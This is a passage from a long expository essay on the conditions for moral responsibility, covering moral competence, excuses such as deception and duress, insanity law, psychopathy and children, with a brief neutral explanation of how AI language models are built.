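# Conditions for moral responsibility: understanding right and wrong, not being deceived, and being able to act otherwise

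## What moral responsibility is and where its conditions come from

A person who is morally responsible for an act can fairly be praised or blamed for it. Calling them responsible implies that they have certain powers and that the act resulted, in the right way, from their using those powers. A being with these powers is a moral agent. Ordinary adults have them, but most people think that very young children and other animals do not. Philosophers have no settled way of dividing up the subject, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but recent work has mostly addressed what it takes to be a responsible agent at all and what a given agent is responsible for.

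Far more of that work concerns blame than praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* offers one reason: people often think blameworthiness exposes a person to sanctions, so getting its conditions right seems more urgent. A person is blameworthy when they are responsible for a wrong act in a way that makes blame fitting, whether or not anyone blames them. The nature of blame itself is a separate dispute.

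The word "responsibility" has other uses. It can mean a duty, as in the claim that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine. "Responsible" can also mean only "the cause of", as when a faulty valve is responsible for a flood. But a person can cause harm without being to blame for it, as when a toddler causes a fire. Similarly, an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect has certainly played a part in causing it, but she may not be to blame.

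Legal liability is different again, because courts and legislatures have reasons besides fault for deciding who must pay or go to prison. A careful employer, for example, may owe damages for an employee's carelessness. Conversely, a man who breaks a promise to a dying friend may deserve blame even though he has broken no law. Law and morality are most alike in criminal trials, where an accused person may escape conviction by showing accident, mistake or insanity. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined the reasons English and American jurists had given for recognising such excuses. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes being answerable for an act, which means having to account for it, from being liable for it, and argues that answerability works in much the same way in morality and criminal law.

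A single example brings out the conditions. A nurse injects a patient with a drug and the patient dies. If she knew what was in the syringe and wanted the patient's money, she is plainly blameworthy. Now change the facts:

- She is severely deluded, and believes that a demon has taken the patient's place and that God requires her to destroy it.
- Someone who wants the patient dead has swapped the vial, and the label promises the antibiotic that the doctor ordered.
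- A gunman stands behind her and will shoot her unless she gives the injection.
- A group has brainwashed her over many months, so that she now wants the patient dead, thinks the matter over calmly and does it.

The nurse's causal role is nearly the same in each case, since she always pushes the plunger, and she has the same duty to protect the patient. Yet almost nobody would judge these nurses the way they judge the greedy one.

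### Force and ignorance in Aristotle

Aristotle opens book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, by observing that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and pardon or even pity them for what they do involuntarily. Anyone who studies virtue, or who drafts laws that set honours and penalties, therefore needs to know which acts are involuntary. Aristotle answers that involuntary acts are those done under compulsion or because of ignorance.

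W. D. Ross translates the term as "compulsion", but Crisp's translation of *Book III* uses "force", which better suits this narrow idea. An act is forced when its origin lies outside the agent and the agent contributes nothing, as when a wind carries a man off. It would be force if an intruder had gripped the nurse's hand and pushed the plunger with it. The gunman instead gives her a terrible reason to act, and she moves her own fingers.

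Aristotle discusses two cases like hers. In one, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and orders him to do something base. In the other, a ship's crew throws its cargo overboard in a storm. He calls such acts mixed, and closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the person chooses them at that moment, though nobody would choose them for their own sake. The person can still be judged for them, and sometimes earns praise for enduring something base for a great end, or pardon when the pressure is more than human nature can stand. But Aristotle thinks a person should die rather than do certain acts, and he finds it absurd to claim that anything "forced" Alcmaeon, in Euripides' play, to kill his mother. He gives no rule for deciding whether a fatal injection is one of these acts, and he says it is hard to state what one should choose and what one should give up for it.

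Aristotle holds that ignorance excuses when it concerns the particulars of the act: what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument, to what end, or how gently. One of his examples closely resembles the swapped vial: a man gives another a draught to save him and kills him. The person must also regret what happened, since someone who feels no vexation on learning the truth has acted "not voluntarily" but not quite involuntarily either. And ignorance must be the cause of the act. A drunk acts *in* ignorance, but because of drink, and Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty in such cases because the man could have avoided getting drunk. In book V, Aristotle uses the same distinction between acting in ignorance and acting because of it to separate excusable involuntary acts from inexcusable ones.

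Aristotle does not excuse ignorance of right and wrong in general. He says that every wicked person is ignorant of what they ought to do, and that people blame them for this ignorance. His view is hard to reconcile with the claim that blame requires moral understanding.

Two of the nurses fit his scheme badly. The deluded nurse is mistaken about a particular, since she takes a patient for a demon, but the mistake is a symptom of something wrong with her judgement as a whole, and Aristotle mentions madness only in passing in this discussion. The brainwashed nurse passes both of his tests, because she knows what is in the syringe and the act originates in her. Aristotle does have a reply to the man who pleads that he is the careless kind. He says that people form their characters by what they repeatedly do, just as a man who has thrown a stone cannot call it back but need not have thrown it.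 That reply does not apply to the brainwashed nurse, because other people formed her character.

### Determinism and the reactive attitudes

Modern philosophers have spent much of their effort on whether anyone could be morally responsible if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. If it is true, the state of the world a century before the nurse's birth, together with those laws, already settled that she would give the injection. Incompatibilists hold that nobody could be responsible in such a world. They typically argue that neither the remote past nor the laws are up to us, so nothing that follows from them is up to us either. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true.

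An old compatibilist argument rests on the difference between being caused and being compelled. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that a man is unfree when he is locked up, chained, or forced at gunpoint to do what he otherwise would not do. Determinism does not compel the greedy nurse in any of these ways, and she acts exactly as she chooses. Hart likewise denied that "he could have done otherwise", as people ordinarily say it, is logically incompatible with the laws a determinist believes in. But if freedom is only the absence of outside hindrance, then the brainwashed nurse is free too, which is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to the whole tradition, noting that people can act as they choose because of indoctrination or mental illness, and that their responsibility is then still in question.

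Some compatibilists had defended blame and punishment as useful ways of regulating behaviour. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture to the British Academy, P. F. Strawson said he thought this was the wrong sort of basis for those practices as we understand them. He thought we should look first at how people respond to each other in ordinary dealings, with resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which he called reactive attitudes. If someone treads on my hand while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. We react to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do. Indignation is the impersonal counterpart of resentment, felt on behalf of others, and guilt is the counterpart we feel about ourselves. All three rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree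 of regard.

Strawson then asked what makes resentment go away, and he sorted the usual pleas into two groups. The first includes "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Someone who accepts such a plea still treats the person as fully responsible in general, and concludes only that this injury showed no lack of regard. The second includes "He's only a child" and "His mind has been systematically perverted". When we accept one of these, we drop the demand for regard, or much of it, and take up what Strawson called the objective attitude. In that attitude, he says, we can fight the person but not quarrel with him, and we see him as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid.

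Gary Watson later supplied the names now in general use. An *excuse* is a fact about one act, such as the swapped vial, that removes or reduces blame from an agent who is otherwise responsible. An *exemption* is a fact about the agent, such as the first nurse's severe delusion, that takes them out of the range of blame altogether. A *justification* is a reason that makes the act permissible, so there is nothing to excuse. Suppose the gunman had told the nurse to inject harmless saline that no doctor had ordered. She would be justified in breaking a hospital rule to save her life. When the drug is fatal, many people would say that the act is still wrong and that the threat excuses it, at least in part. Strawson's first group includes both excuses and justifications, since it covers the person who did not know and the person who had acceptable, overriding reasons for causing the injury.

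The brainwashed nurse seems to belong in Strawson's second group, since his phrase about a perverted mind fits her. But she can follow an accusation and argue back, and it feels odd to regard her merely as something to manage. Chevarie Cossette (2024) describes cases of engineered character as the main dispute between historicists, who hold that such a past can undermine responsibility, and structuralists, who answer that the manipulated person is not so different from anyone acting responsibly for the first time.

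Strawson argued that determinism would not make any of the pleas true of everybody. It would not mean that nobody knows what he is doing or that everyone is deranged, and abnormality cannot be the universal condition. He also thought that people are too deeply committed to personal relationships to give up the reactive attitudes because of a theory.

Strawson later conceded that the first of these arguments was either invalid or assumed what it set out to prove. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, discusses the little-read 1995 exchange in which he did so. The philosopher Rajendra Prasad had objected that determinism might make resentment inappropriate by itself, without making any of the familiar pleas true. Strawson then listed conditions for responsibility, which he had not done in 1962. A responsible agent is under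 no overwhelming compulsion and has the resources and the opportunity to do otherwise. Ideally, he also knows what he is doing, is aware of other possibilities, and chooses in the light of his own beliefs and attitudes. Strawson thought that none of this conflicts with the claim that every event has a cause. De Mesel reads this as a change of emphasis, with the conditions describing how the concept of responsibility operates and the reactive attitudes explaining why people have such a concept at all.

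### Two conditions and the list of three

Most of Strawson's late list falls under knowledge or control, the two conditions philosophers usually name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. The control condition requires that the agent had enough freedom or control over the act. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and why it mattered. Chevarie Cossette notes that some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition. This makes some sense, because a nurse who doesn't know what is in the vial doesn't control whether she kills.

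A more everyday list has three conditions: the person could understand right and wrong, nobody had deceived them, and they could have acted otherwise. These do not correspond neatly to the philosophers' two conditions.

Understanding right and wrong is a standing capacity, which the nurse has even when she is asleep or doing something that doesn't draw on it. Philosophers call it moral competence, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. It bears on both conditions because without it she could not be aware that an act is wrong or use that awareness to guide her actions. Lacking this capacity exempts a person from moral responsibility, whereas being deceived or unable to act otherwise normally excuses them for a particular act.

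Freedom from deception is one part of the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things an agent may need to be aware of: the act itself under a fitting description, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. The nurse was unaware of the first three because someone had swapped the vial. She believed that she was giving an antibiotic, that this was right, and that it would help.

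On one reading, the control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise. This reading has had a serious alternative since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a person seems responsible even though he could not have acted otherwise. On the alternative reading, control depends on how the act came about, especially on whether the person acted for her own reasons.

The three conditions are incomplete. If the vial was mislabelled because a machine at the factory jammed, no one has deceived the nurse, but her excuse is just as good, so the second condition has to cover all blameless ignorance. Duress is a bigger omission. The nurse at gunpoint knows right from wrong, knows what the drug will do, and could refuse and be shot. She meets all three conditions, yet most people would still blame her less than the greedy nurse, or not at all. "Could have acted otherwise"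 can be stretched to mean "had a reasonable alternative", but that adds a judgement about how much we may fairly ask of a person, which is different from what she was able to do. The brainwashed nurse also meets the three conditions on a plain reading, if her captors left her moral understanding intact. Either her history matters in its own right, or the ability to do otherwise has to mean more than that she would have refused if she had wanted to.

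### Attributability and accountability

Part of the difficulty with her case may be that "responsible" has two meanings even within morals, which Watson distinguished in 1996. An act is *attributable* to someone when it expresses what they are like and, as Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarizes it, where they stand on questions of value. A person is *accountable* for an act when others may fairly make demands on them and apply sanctions if they fall short. Accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Watson thought that a wretched upbringing might make it unfair to hold someone to standards they had hardly any chance to learn to respect, even if their cruelty was truly their own.

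With this distinction, we can say that the killing expresses the values the nurse now has, even though it may be unfair to punish her for it. It is doubtful, however, that we can learn anything about the deluded nurse's values from her act.

Watson took the idea from a disagreement with Susan Wolf. Wolf held that when trauma has made an agent's real self what it is, tracing a bad act to that self shows only a superficial form of responsibility. Watson replied that judgements tracing acts to an agent's self are central to ethical life, though he agreed that holding someone to account requires more. Other philosophers doubt that there are two kinds of responsibility and argue that a single notion underlies both.

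### What an AI system is

People now raise these questions about AI systems too, and the answers depend partly on how developers make those systems. Most of the systems at issue are language models, which are computer programs that take in text and produce text. A language model consists largely of a long list of numbers, often many billions, which together determine how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To set these numbers, engineers run the program over an enormous body of text and have it predict each next piece. After every batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The resulting program can continue almost any kind of writing, including both a doctor's advice and a swindler's letter.

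Developers then train the model on examples of the replies they want, and have people, other models or automatic checks score the replies it produces. A similar training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. Much of a commercial assistant's usual manner, including what it refuses to do, comes from this stage.

Finally, developers connect the model to tools. Surrounding software detects outputs in a set format, carries out the action they specify, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email, and adds the result to the model's next input. By repeating this loop, a system can work through a long task with little supervision. Engineers call such a system an "agent", which implies much less than "moral agent". The model's numbers usually stay fixed while the system runs, so its only information about its present circumstances is what training left in those numbers and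 what its developers, users and tools supply as input.

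## The capacity to understand right and wrong

Most people would exempt the deluded nurse from blame because she cannot tell right from wrong, but this explanation doesn't distinguish between several abilities. A person with moral competence can understand that an act is wrong, treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it, and act on that reason. An illness could destroy any one of these abilities and leave the others intact, which is easier to see if we vary her delusion.

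In the original story, the nurse believes the patient is a demon. Her moral principles may be sound, but she does not know what she is doing. Suppose instead that she knows who the patient is and that the law forbids killing him, but believes that God has commanded his death and that it is right to obey. This obedient nurse would put the syringe down if she could understand that killing him is wrong, but she cannot.

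Her illness might instead leave her beliefs intact but take away her concern. This indifferent nurse can say that killing a patient is wrong, and she could pass an exam in nursing ethics, but she doesn't care that it is wrong. Or she might know that the killing is wrong and care deeply about that, but be unable to stop herself. This compelled nurse differs from the nurse at gunpoint, who could refuse, though she would be shot.

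All of these are failures of capacity. The greedy nurse also gives the patient's life no weight, but we assume that she could. It is often hard to tell from the outside whether someone can't respond to a moral reason or won't, and much of the disagreement about moral competence stems from that difficulty. A competent person can still make a sincere moral mistake, and whether the mistake excuses her is a separate question.

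The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the ability to recognise reasons "receptivity" and the ability to act on them "reactivity". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a responsible person need not recognise every good reason, but the reasons she does recognise must form an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons. Suppose a nurse would withhold a drug that gives the patient a rash but not a drug that kills him. She has recognised a reason, but she does not understand how reasons fit together, because anyone who thinks a rash is reason enough to withhold a drug should think the same of death.

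### Fairness and the tyrant's son

Many philosophers defend the requirement of moral competence by appealing to fairness, and R. Jay Wallace has developed the argument in detail. Blame exposes people to unwelcome things such as resentment, reproach or the loss of others' trust. Blaming people is fair only if they had a reasonable chance to avoid these things by acting morally. Someone who cannot recognise moral reasons or respond to them never had that chance, so blaming them is unfair.

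Wolf (1987) gave the best-known case in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator who raises him to become the same kind of ruler, and he does. He imprisons and tortures his subjects. Nobody forces him to do this; he wants to, and he is glad that he wants to. According to philosophers who hold people responsible for whatever expresses their real selves, JoJo is fully responsible. Wolf thought he might well not be, because his upbringing had made him unable to see that his actions are wrong.

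Wolf argued that JoJo is not responsible because he lacks sanity, by which she meant the ability to see the world as it is, including what is good and bad in it. If he were excused because his father made him what he is, it could seem that responsible people must have made themselves, which nobody has done. A sane person can notice that some of her values are bad and try to change them, even though she didn't create herself. On this account, JoJo's childhood matters only because it left him unable to see that some things are wrong. A man with the same inability from a brain injury would have the same claim to exemption, but a man with JoJo's childhood who could see that torture is wrong would have no claim on this ground.

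Wolf relied on what she took to be people's ordinary reaction to JoJo. *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) reports that experimental data on people's reactions do not seem to support her. This weakens JoJo as a counterexample to the real-self view, which is why Wolf originally introduced him. It weakens the argument from fairness less, since a majority can accept an unfair practice.

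A harder problem is that JoJo seems to have had a chance to avoid blame. He could have spared a prisoner out of boredom, and then nobody would have blamed him for torturing that prisoner. A defender of the argument has to say that a fair chance means being able to avoid wrongdoing for the right reasons, and that JoJo could only have avoided it by luck. She also has to show that blame can be unfair. Gideon Rosen argues that resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and Jada Twedt Strabbing argues that it includes the thought that he could have acted with better will. If either is right, resentment of JoJo is inaccurate. But perhaps resentment only involves recognizing ill will. In that case resenting JoJo may be accurate, just as fear of a dangerous animal is accurate, and it would be odd to call that fear unfair to the animal.

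### Watson and the case of Robert Harris

The other main argument for the condition starts from a gap in Strawson's lecture. Strawson said that we respond to good and ill will, but this doesn't explain why we exempt a malicious child or a hostile psychotic person. Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, a French translation of a 1987 essay, offered an explanation using Strawson's own ideas. Strawson thought resentment involves a demand for regard, and Watson argued that this demand makes sense only when its target can understand it. A toddler who bites her brother doesn't yet have the idea of reasonable regard, so it doesn't make sense to resent her.

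Watson's point was that blaming a toddler fails as a moral demand, even though scolding often changes how small children behave. On his view, the most direct expression of resentment is a complaint to the person who did the wrong, though people often keep their resentment to themselves. Michael McKenna later built a full theory on this idea, in which an act, the blame that answers it and the wrongdoer's apology or defence are successive moves in a conversation. He argued that a badly impaired person cannot make even the opening move, because nothing she does can express the kind of will that blame responds to.

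If blame is an invitation to moral dialogue, it seems out of place with someone who will never accept the invitation. The argument could therefore excuse the worst people because they are so evil. Watson tested it on the case of Robert Harris, a real murderer whose story he took from a long newspaper report.

On 5 July 1978, in California, Harris and his younger brother Daniel wanted a car for a bank robbery and found two sixteen-year-old boys eating lunch in one. Harris, who was 25, made the boys drive to a canyon and promised nobody would hurt them. As they walked away, he shot one in the back, chased the other down a hill and shot him four times, then came back and killed the first boy with a shot to the head. About fifteen minutes later, he ate one of their hamburgers. He laughed at Daniel for feeling sick and suggested it would be fun to pose as policemen and break the news to the boys'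 parents. Some of his fellow prisoners on death row planned a party for the day of his execution.

Harris is not a candidate for moral dialogue. But Watson thought that Harris, unlike a small child, understood the demand for regard and rejected it. His refusal to talk communicated that rejection, and it makes indignation stronger. Watson concluded that blame requires understanding, but doesn't require the wrongdoer to share our values or be open to persuasion.

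Harris was born more than two months early, hours after his father kicked his mother in the stomach. His father, an alcoholic who was twice convicted of sexually assaulting his daughters, denied that the boy was his. His mother came to hate him and pushed him away when he tried to touch her. At fourteen he went to a federal youth prison, where, according to his sister, other inmates raped him several times. As a boy he had cried when Bambi's mother died, but he grew up to torture cats and dogs.

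Watson noticed that this history changes how people feel about Harris without changing their judgement that he is cruel. It does not reveal a new incapacity, because his crimes had already shown how little he cared for others. It also doesn't prove that he was bound to turn out as he did, since his sister said that most of the nine children had managed more or less normal lives. Watson thought the history makes us ambivalent, because we feel sympathy for the boy and indignation at the man, and suspect that with such a childhood we might have become as bad. Craig Agule similarly thinks that blame and sympathy are both fitting for wrongdoers with terrible pasts. He adds that we can learn more from their cases about whether and how to blame than about the nature of moral responsibility.

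The argument from fairness requires more competence than the argument from address. On Watson's reading, Harris could understand an accusation, which is enough for blame to be intelligible. But he may have been like the indifferent nurse, able to identify a wrong but unable to care about it. If so, he had no fair chance of doing right for the right reasons, and he would be exempt under Wallace's argument. We cannot tell from a newspaper report whether Harris was unable to care or refused to. Watson later changed his position, allowing that a person with serious moral impairments can do wrong in a way that bears on blame, even if the impairments undermine that person's accountability for it.

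### The attributionist reply

Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert reject the requirement that wrongdoers be able to see that their acts are wrong. They hold that people can be blamed for an act when it reflects their own judgements about what matters. Scanlon considers a rational being who sees no force in moral reasons. Such a being can still understand that an act will injure someone and judge that the injury is no reason to hold back. JoJo makes this judgement about his prisoners every day. The judgement is contemptuous, and the prisoners have grounds to resent it whether or not he could have judged better.

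Neil Levy and David Shoemaker answer that contempt takes more than this. Someone who cannot understand the norms he breaks may fail to respect others without disrespecting them. A lion does not respect a zebra, but it would be silly to accuse it of disrespect. The comparison seems unfair to the attributionist, however. A lion has no view about whether the zebra's pain matters, while JoJo can consider whether his prisoners' pain matters and decide that it doesn't.

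Another worry is that attributionists are describing something other than blame. Critics including Levy and Wallace say that attributionist blame comes too close to being only a negative appraisal, such as calling JoJo cruel. Several attributionists reply that blame is a form of protest. A victim who protests refuses to accept that it is permissible to treat her this way, and she can do this with dignity in front of a torturer who will never understand her. This seems right about the victim, but it gives less support to hardship that other people might impose on JoJo later, since a protest does not have to hurt the person it opposes.

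Attributionists can excuse a nurse who takes her patient for a demon, because she has not judged that the patient's life is worthless, and a toddler, who may have no settled judgement about anybody's life. But they deny that blameworthy agents must also be able to get the moral answer right. Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability does not settle the dispute, because attributionists claim that once an act is attributable to someone in the right way, accountability requires nothing more. The two sides disagree about whether holding someone to account is a burden that has to be fair to them or only an accurate response to how they have treated others.

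### How the insanity tests divide the cases

Criminal courts have to settle the matter because juries must reach verdicts. The most influential rule dates from 1843, when the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten of murdering the prime minister's secretary. The judges answered that a defence of insanity requires "a defect of reason, from disease of the mind". The defect must have prevented the accused from knowing the nature and quality of his act or, if he did know that, from knowing that it was wrong.

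Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), described these as tests of cognitive capacity and moral capacity. She noted that from the mid-nineteenth century some American states added a test of volitional capacity, for defendants whose illness prevented them from controlling their actions. A few courts went further and excused any crime that was the product of mental disease.

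The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published its Model Penal Code in 1962 to guide state legislatures. Section 4.01 excuses a defendant if mental disease or defect leaves him without "substantial capacity" to appreciate the criminality of his conduct, or without substantial capacity to conform his conduct to the law. States could replace "criminality" with "wrongfulness". The drafters chose "appreciate" because it implies more than the ability to recite a rule, and "substantial" because few defendants have lost a capacity completely.

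The word "wrong" in the M'Naghten rules may mean illegal or immoral. In 1915 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, described a mother who kills the child she loves under the delusion that God has ordained the sacrifice. She knows what she is doing and that it is illegal. The jury must convict her if "wrong" means illegal, but she has a defence if it means immoral. Sixteen American states have adopted the legal reading, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. That reading makes a jury's task easier, because a defendant who hid the body or ran from the police probably knew that the act was a crime. But a person could know that an act is a crime without being able to see why nobody should do it, and so have none of the moral competence that Wallace and Wolf have in mind.

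The moral reading also has a difficulty, because the mother in Cardozo's example presumably knows that other people would call the killing immoral as well as illegal. She thinks God's command overrides their opinion. A court that wants to acquit her therefore has to treat responsibility as requiring more than knowledge of society's standards, and some judges have treated a delusion of divine command as a special case.

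The table applies these rules to the four versions of the nurse, on the assumption that each has a serious mental illness.

| The nurse | Kansas | M'Naghten, "wrong" as immoral | M'Naghten, "wrong" as illegal | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the patient for a demon | Defence | Defence | Defence | Defence |
| Obeys what she believes is God's command | No defence | Defence | No defence | Defence under "wrongfulness", doubtful under "criminality" |
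| Knows it is wrong but is indifferent | No defence | Probably no defence | No defence | Arguable, depending on "appreciate" |
| Knows it is wrong but cannot stop | No defence | No defence | No defence | Defence |

Kansas has the narrowest rule. Since the 1990s its law has allowed mental illness as a defence only when it prevented the defendant from forming the intention the crime requires. James Kahler challenged this rule after shooting dead his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two teenage daughters. He argued that the Constitution forbids a state to convict a person who could not tell right from wrong. At his trial he could offer evidence that severe depression had prevented him from intending to kill, but the jury convicted him and chose the death penalty.

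The Court ruled against him by six votes to three. A state's rule of criminal responsibility violates due process only if it offends a principle so deeply rooted that it is fundamental, and Kagan found the history too mixed to establish such a principle. The thirteenth-century jurist Bracton had compared the madman to an animal without reason, and she read him as describing a man who cannot intend anything. She also noted that Kansas lets a convicted defendant raise any kind of mental incapacity at sentencing, and that a judge may then send him to a mental health facility instead of prison.

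In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer imagined two killers. Because of severe mental illness, one thinks the person he shoots is a dog, and the other thinks a dog has ordered him to shoot a person. Kansas can convict only the second, and Breyer saw no moral difference that would justify this. He also read Bracton's old comparison with animals differently. He argued that a lion stalking its prey intends to kill but commits no crime because it cannot judge what it does, so the comparison must have concerned judgement as well as intention. According to *Opinion analysis* (Howe, 2020), Breyer counted 45 states, along with the federal government and the District of Columbia, whose insanity defences take some account of whether defendants are morally responsible.

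Breyer's example of the two killers is hard to answer if criminal guilt is supposed to match blameworthiness. Kansas replies that a person who kills on purpose is never entirely blameless, though his delusion makes him less culpable. The state thus treats moral incapacity as closer to a partial excuse than an exemption. The Court held that states may choose for themselves, but it did not endorse Kansas's view of blame.

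### Psychopathy

A person with psychopathy may be the closest real-life example of the indifferent nurse. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which a trained rater scores from 0 to 40 after an interview and a review of the person's records. Many American states follow the Model Penal Code in barring psychopaths from the insanity defence. The Code does this by excluding any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

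Philosophers who favour exempting psychopaths from moral responsibility have often cited an experiment in the psychologist James Blair's *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). Blair used a test, taken from research on children, of what psychologists call the moral/conventional distinction. Most people treat hitting someone as wrong even if a teacher permits it, but treat talking in class as wrong only because there is a rule against it. Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, all patients in British high-security hospitals. He told them short stories about children who broke a moral or a conventional rule, and asked whether the act was all right, how serious it was, why it was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

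The other offenders distinguished moral rules from conventions, but the psychopaths, as a group, did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions. Instead, they said that breaking a convention would be wrong even with permission. He suggested that these men, who had an interest in appearing reformed, were condemning everything to be safe. Someone who understood the difference might give the same answers for that reason, so the result is weak evidence that psychopaths cannot understand it. The study also had only ten people in each group, which is a very small sample.

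Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version in which participants could not do well by calling every act wrong. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), they gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts, told them how many would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them to pick out which ones. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

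A meta-analysis by Jared Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2018), pooled studies that used a wider range of moral tasks. More psychopathic people gave somewhat unusual answers, but the correlations were only about 0.16 for decisions about moral dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounts for less than three per cent of the variation in their answers.

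If Blair's original result had held up, it would have suggested that psychopaths can't grasp what makes moral wrongs different, and both the fairness argument and the argument from address would have given some reason to exempt them. The later findings make that hard to maintain for psychopaths in general, but they don't show that psychopaths are fully competent. Sorting acts correctly takes only knowledge of how other people classify them, which the indifferent nurse has. A sorting task doesn't measure whether psychopaths can treat someone's pain as a reason to stop, or whether they can act on that reason when angry or tempted. An attributionist would not need to know either of these things before blaming them, because a person who knows that he is hurting someone and thinks it doesn't matter has already shown contempt.

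### Children

Children have long been the law's model for incapacity. In 1628, Edward Coke put the age of discretion at fourteen and compared the madman to a child below that age. Matthew Hale, in a work published a century later, allowed that a younger child could be guilty if he "had discretion to judge between good and evil". Hale's rule fits the facts better than a fixed age, because children acquire moral competence gradually and unevenly.

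Watson describes some of the stages in which children acquire this capacity. A very young child has little idea that other people are real in the way she is. Later she learns that hitting hurts, but not that words can, or how many subtle ways there are to hurt someone's feelings. Even when she mostly understands these things, she may lack the idea of a justification, or of how much regard one person can reasonably expect from another. This competence varies with the subject matter as well as with age, so a nine-year-old may be quite blameworthy for stealing a friend's money and hardly blameworthy for a joke that humiliates the friend.

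Parents start holding children responsible before the children can fully understand right and wrong. They reproach a four-year-old for snatching a toy as if she already understood fairness, and such reproaches are part of how she comes to understand it. Philosophers such as Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer justify holding people responsible largely on the grounds that it can develop such capacities. Their approach makes good sense of parents' reproaches, but it does not follow that the child already deserves them. Most parents temper their indignation because they know she does not fully understand.

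The way children develop also casts doubt on how much the experiments with psychopaths can establish. Most children begin to tell moral rules from conventional ones at about three or four, long before anybody would hold them fully responsible for what they do. At that age they may still be poor at imagining what another person feels, weighing one reason against another, or stopping themselves when they want something badly. An adult who passed a test of whether they can tell the two kinds of rules apart could also lack any of these abilities.

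## Ignorance and deception as excuses

A person can have all of these abilities and still do something terrible because she doesn't know an important fact. The nurse whose vial someone swapped knows and cares that killing patients is wrong, and she would have put the syringe down if she had known what was in it. Her excuse is ignorance, but she was ignorant of several things, and philosophers disagree about which of them matter.

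### What a blameworthy person is aware of

A blameworthy person is normally aware of her act under a description that shows what is wrong with it. A nurse who unknowingly injects a patient with poison is aware that she is giving an injection, but not that she is poisoning someone.

To be morally responsible for what follows from her act, a person must also have some idea of what will follow. Suppose a spiteful nurse gives a patient a drug that she expects to make him sick for a day, and it kills him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement that bears on such cases. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the nurse must have believed her act could cause the kind of event that occurred, so she is to blame for making him sick but not for his death. Fischer and others think it is enough that she expected some harm. Philosophers usually soften the requirement by asking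 what she could reasonably have foreseen.

A person who does something wrong may be aware that it is wrong, or only aware of the features that make it wrong. A slaveholder in the ancient world who beat a slave knew that he was hurting a man who wanted him to stop, but he may never have thought it was wrong. If awareness of those features is enough for blame, people with appalling moral views can be blameworthy as long as they know the facts.

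Levy adds that a person must believe she has an alternative. If a nurse sees an automatic pump delivering the wrong drug and mistakenly believes that nobody can turn it off, it would be harsh to blame her for leaving it on. Carolina Sartorio denies that this is a general requirement. Suppose the greedy nurse also believes that a pump will deliver the poison whatever she does, but she injects it herself for the money without giving this any thought. Her belief played no part in her decision, so it is hard to see how it could excuse her.

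This awareness can fall short of knowledge. Rosen describes a man called Dorfman who buys arsenic to put in his wife's tea. The chemist is a notorious liar who often sells sugar as arsenic, so Dorfman has no good reason to trust him, but this time the arsenic is real and Mrs Dorfman dies. Dorfman's evidence was too poor for him to *know* that he was poisoning her, but he correctly believed that he was, and his lack of knowledge makes him no less to blame.

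Some philosophers, including Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji, go further and say that the belief need not be true. If someone had secretly replaced the greedy nurse's poison with the correct antibiotic, she would have cured her patient while trying to murder him. On their view, she would still be blameworthy. Anyone who thinks people can be blameworthy only for wrong acts has to say that she is to blame for the attempt.

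### Why being deceived excuses

The person who swapped the vial kept the nurse from knowing what she was doing and gave her good reason to believe something false. The label named the drug the doctor had ordered, and a nurse who refused to trust labels could not treat anyone.

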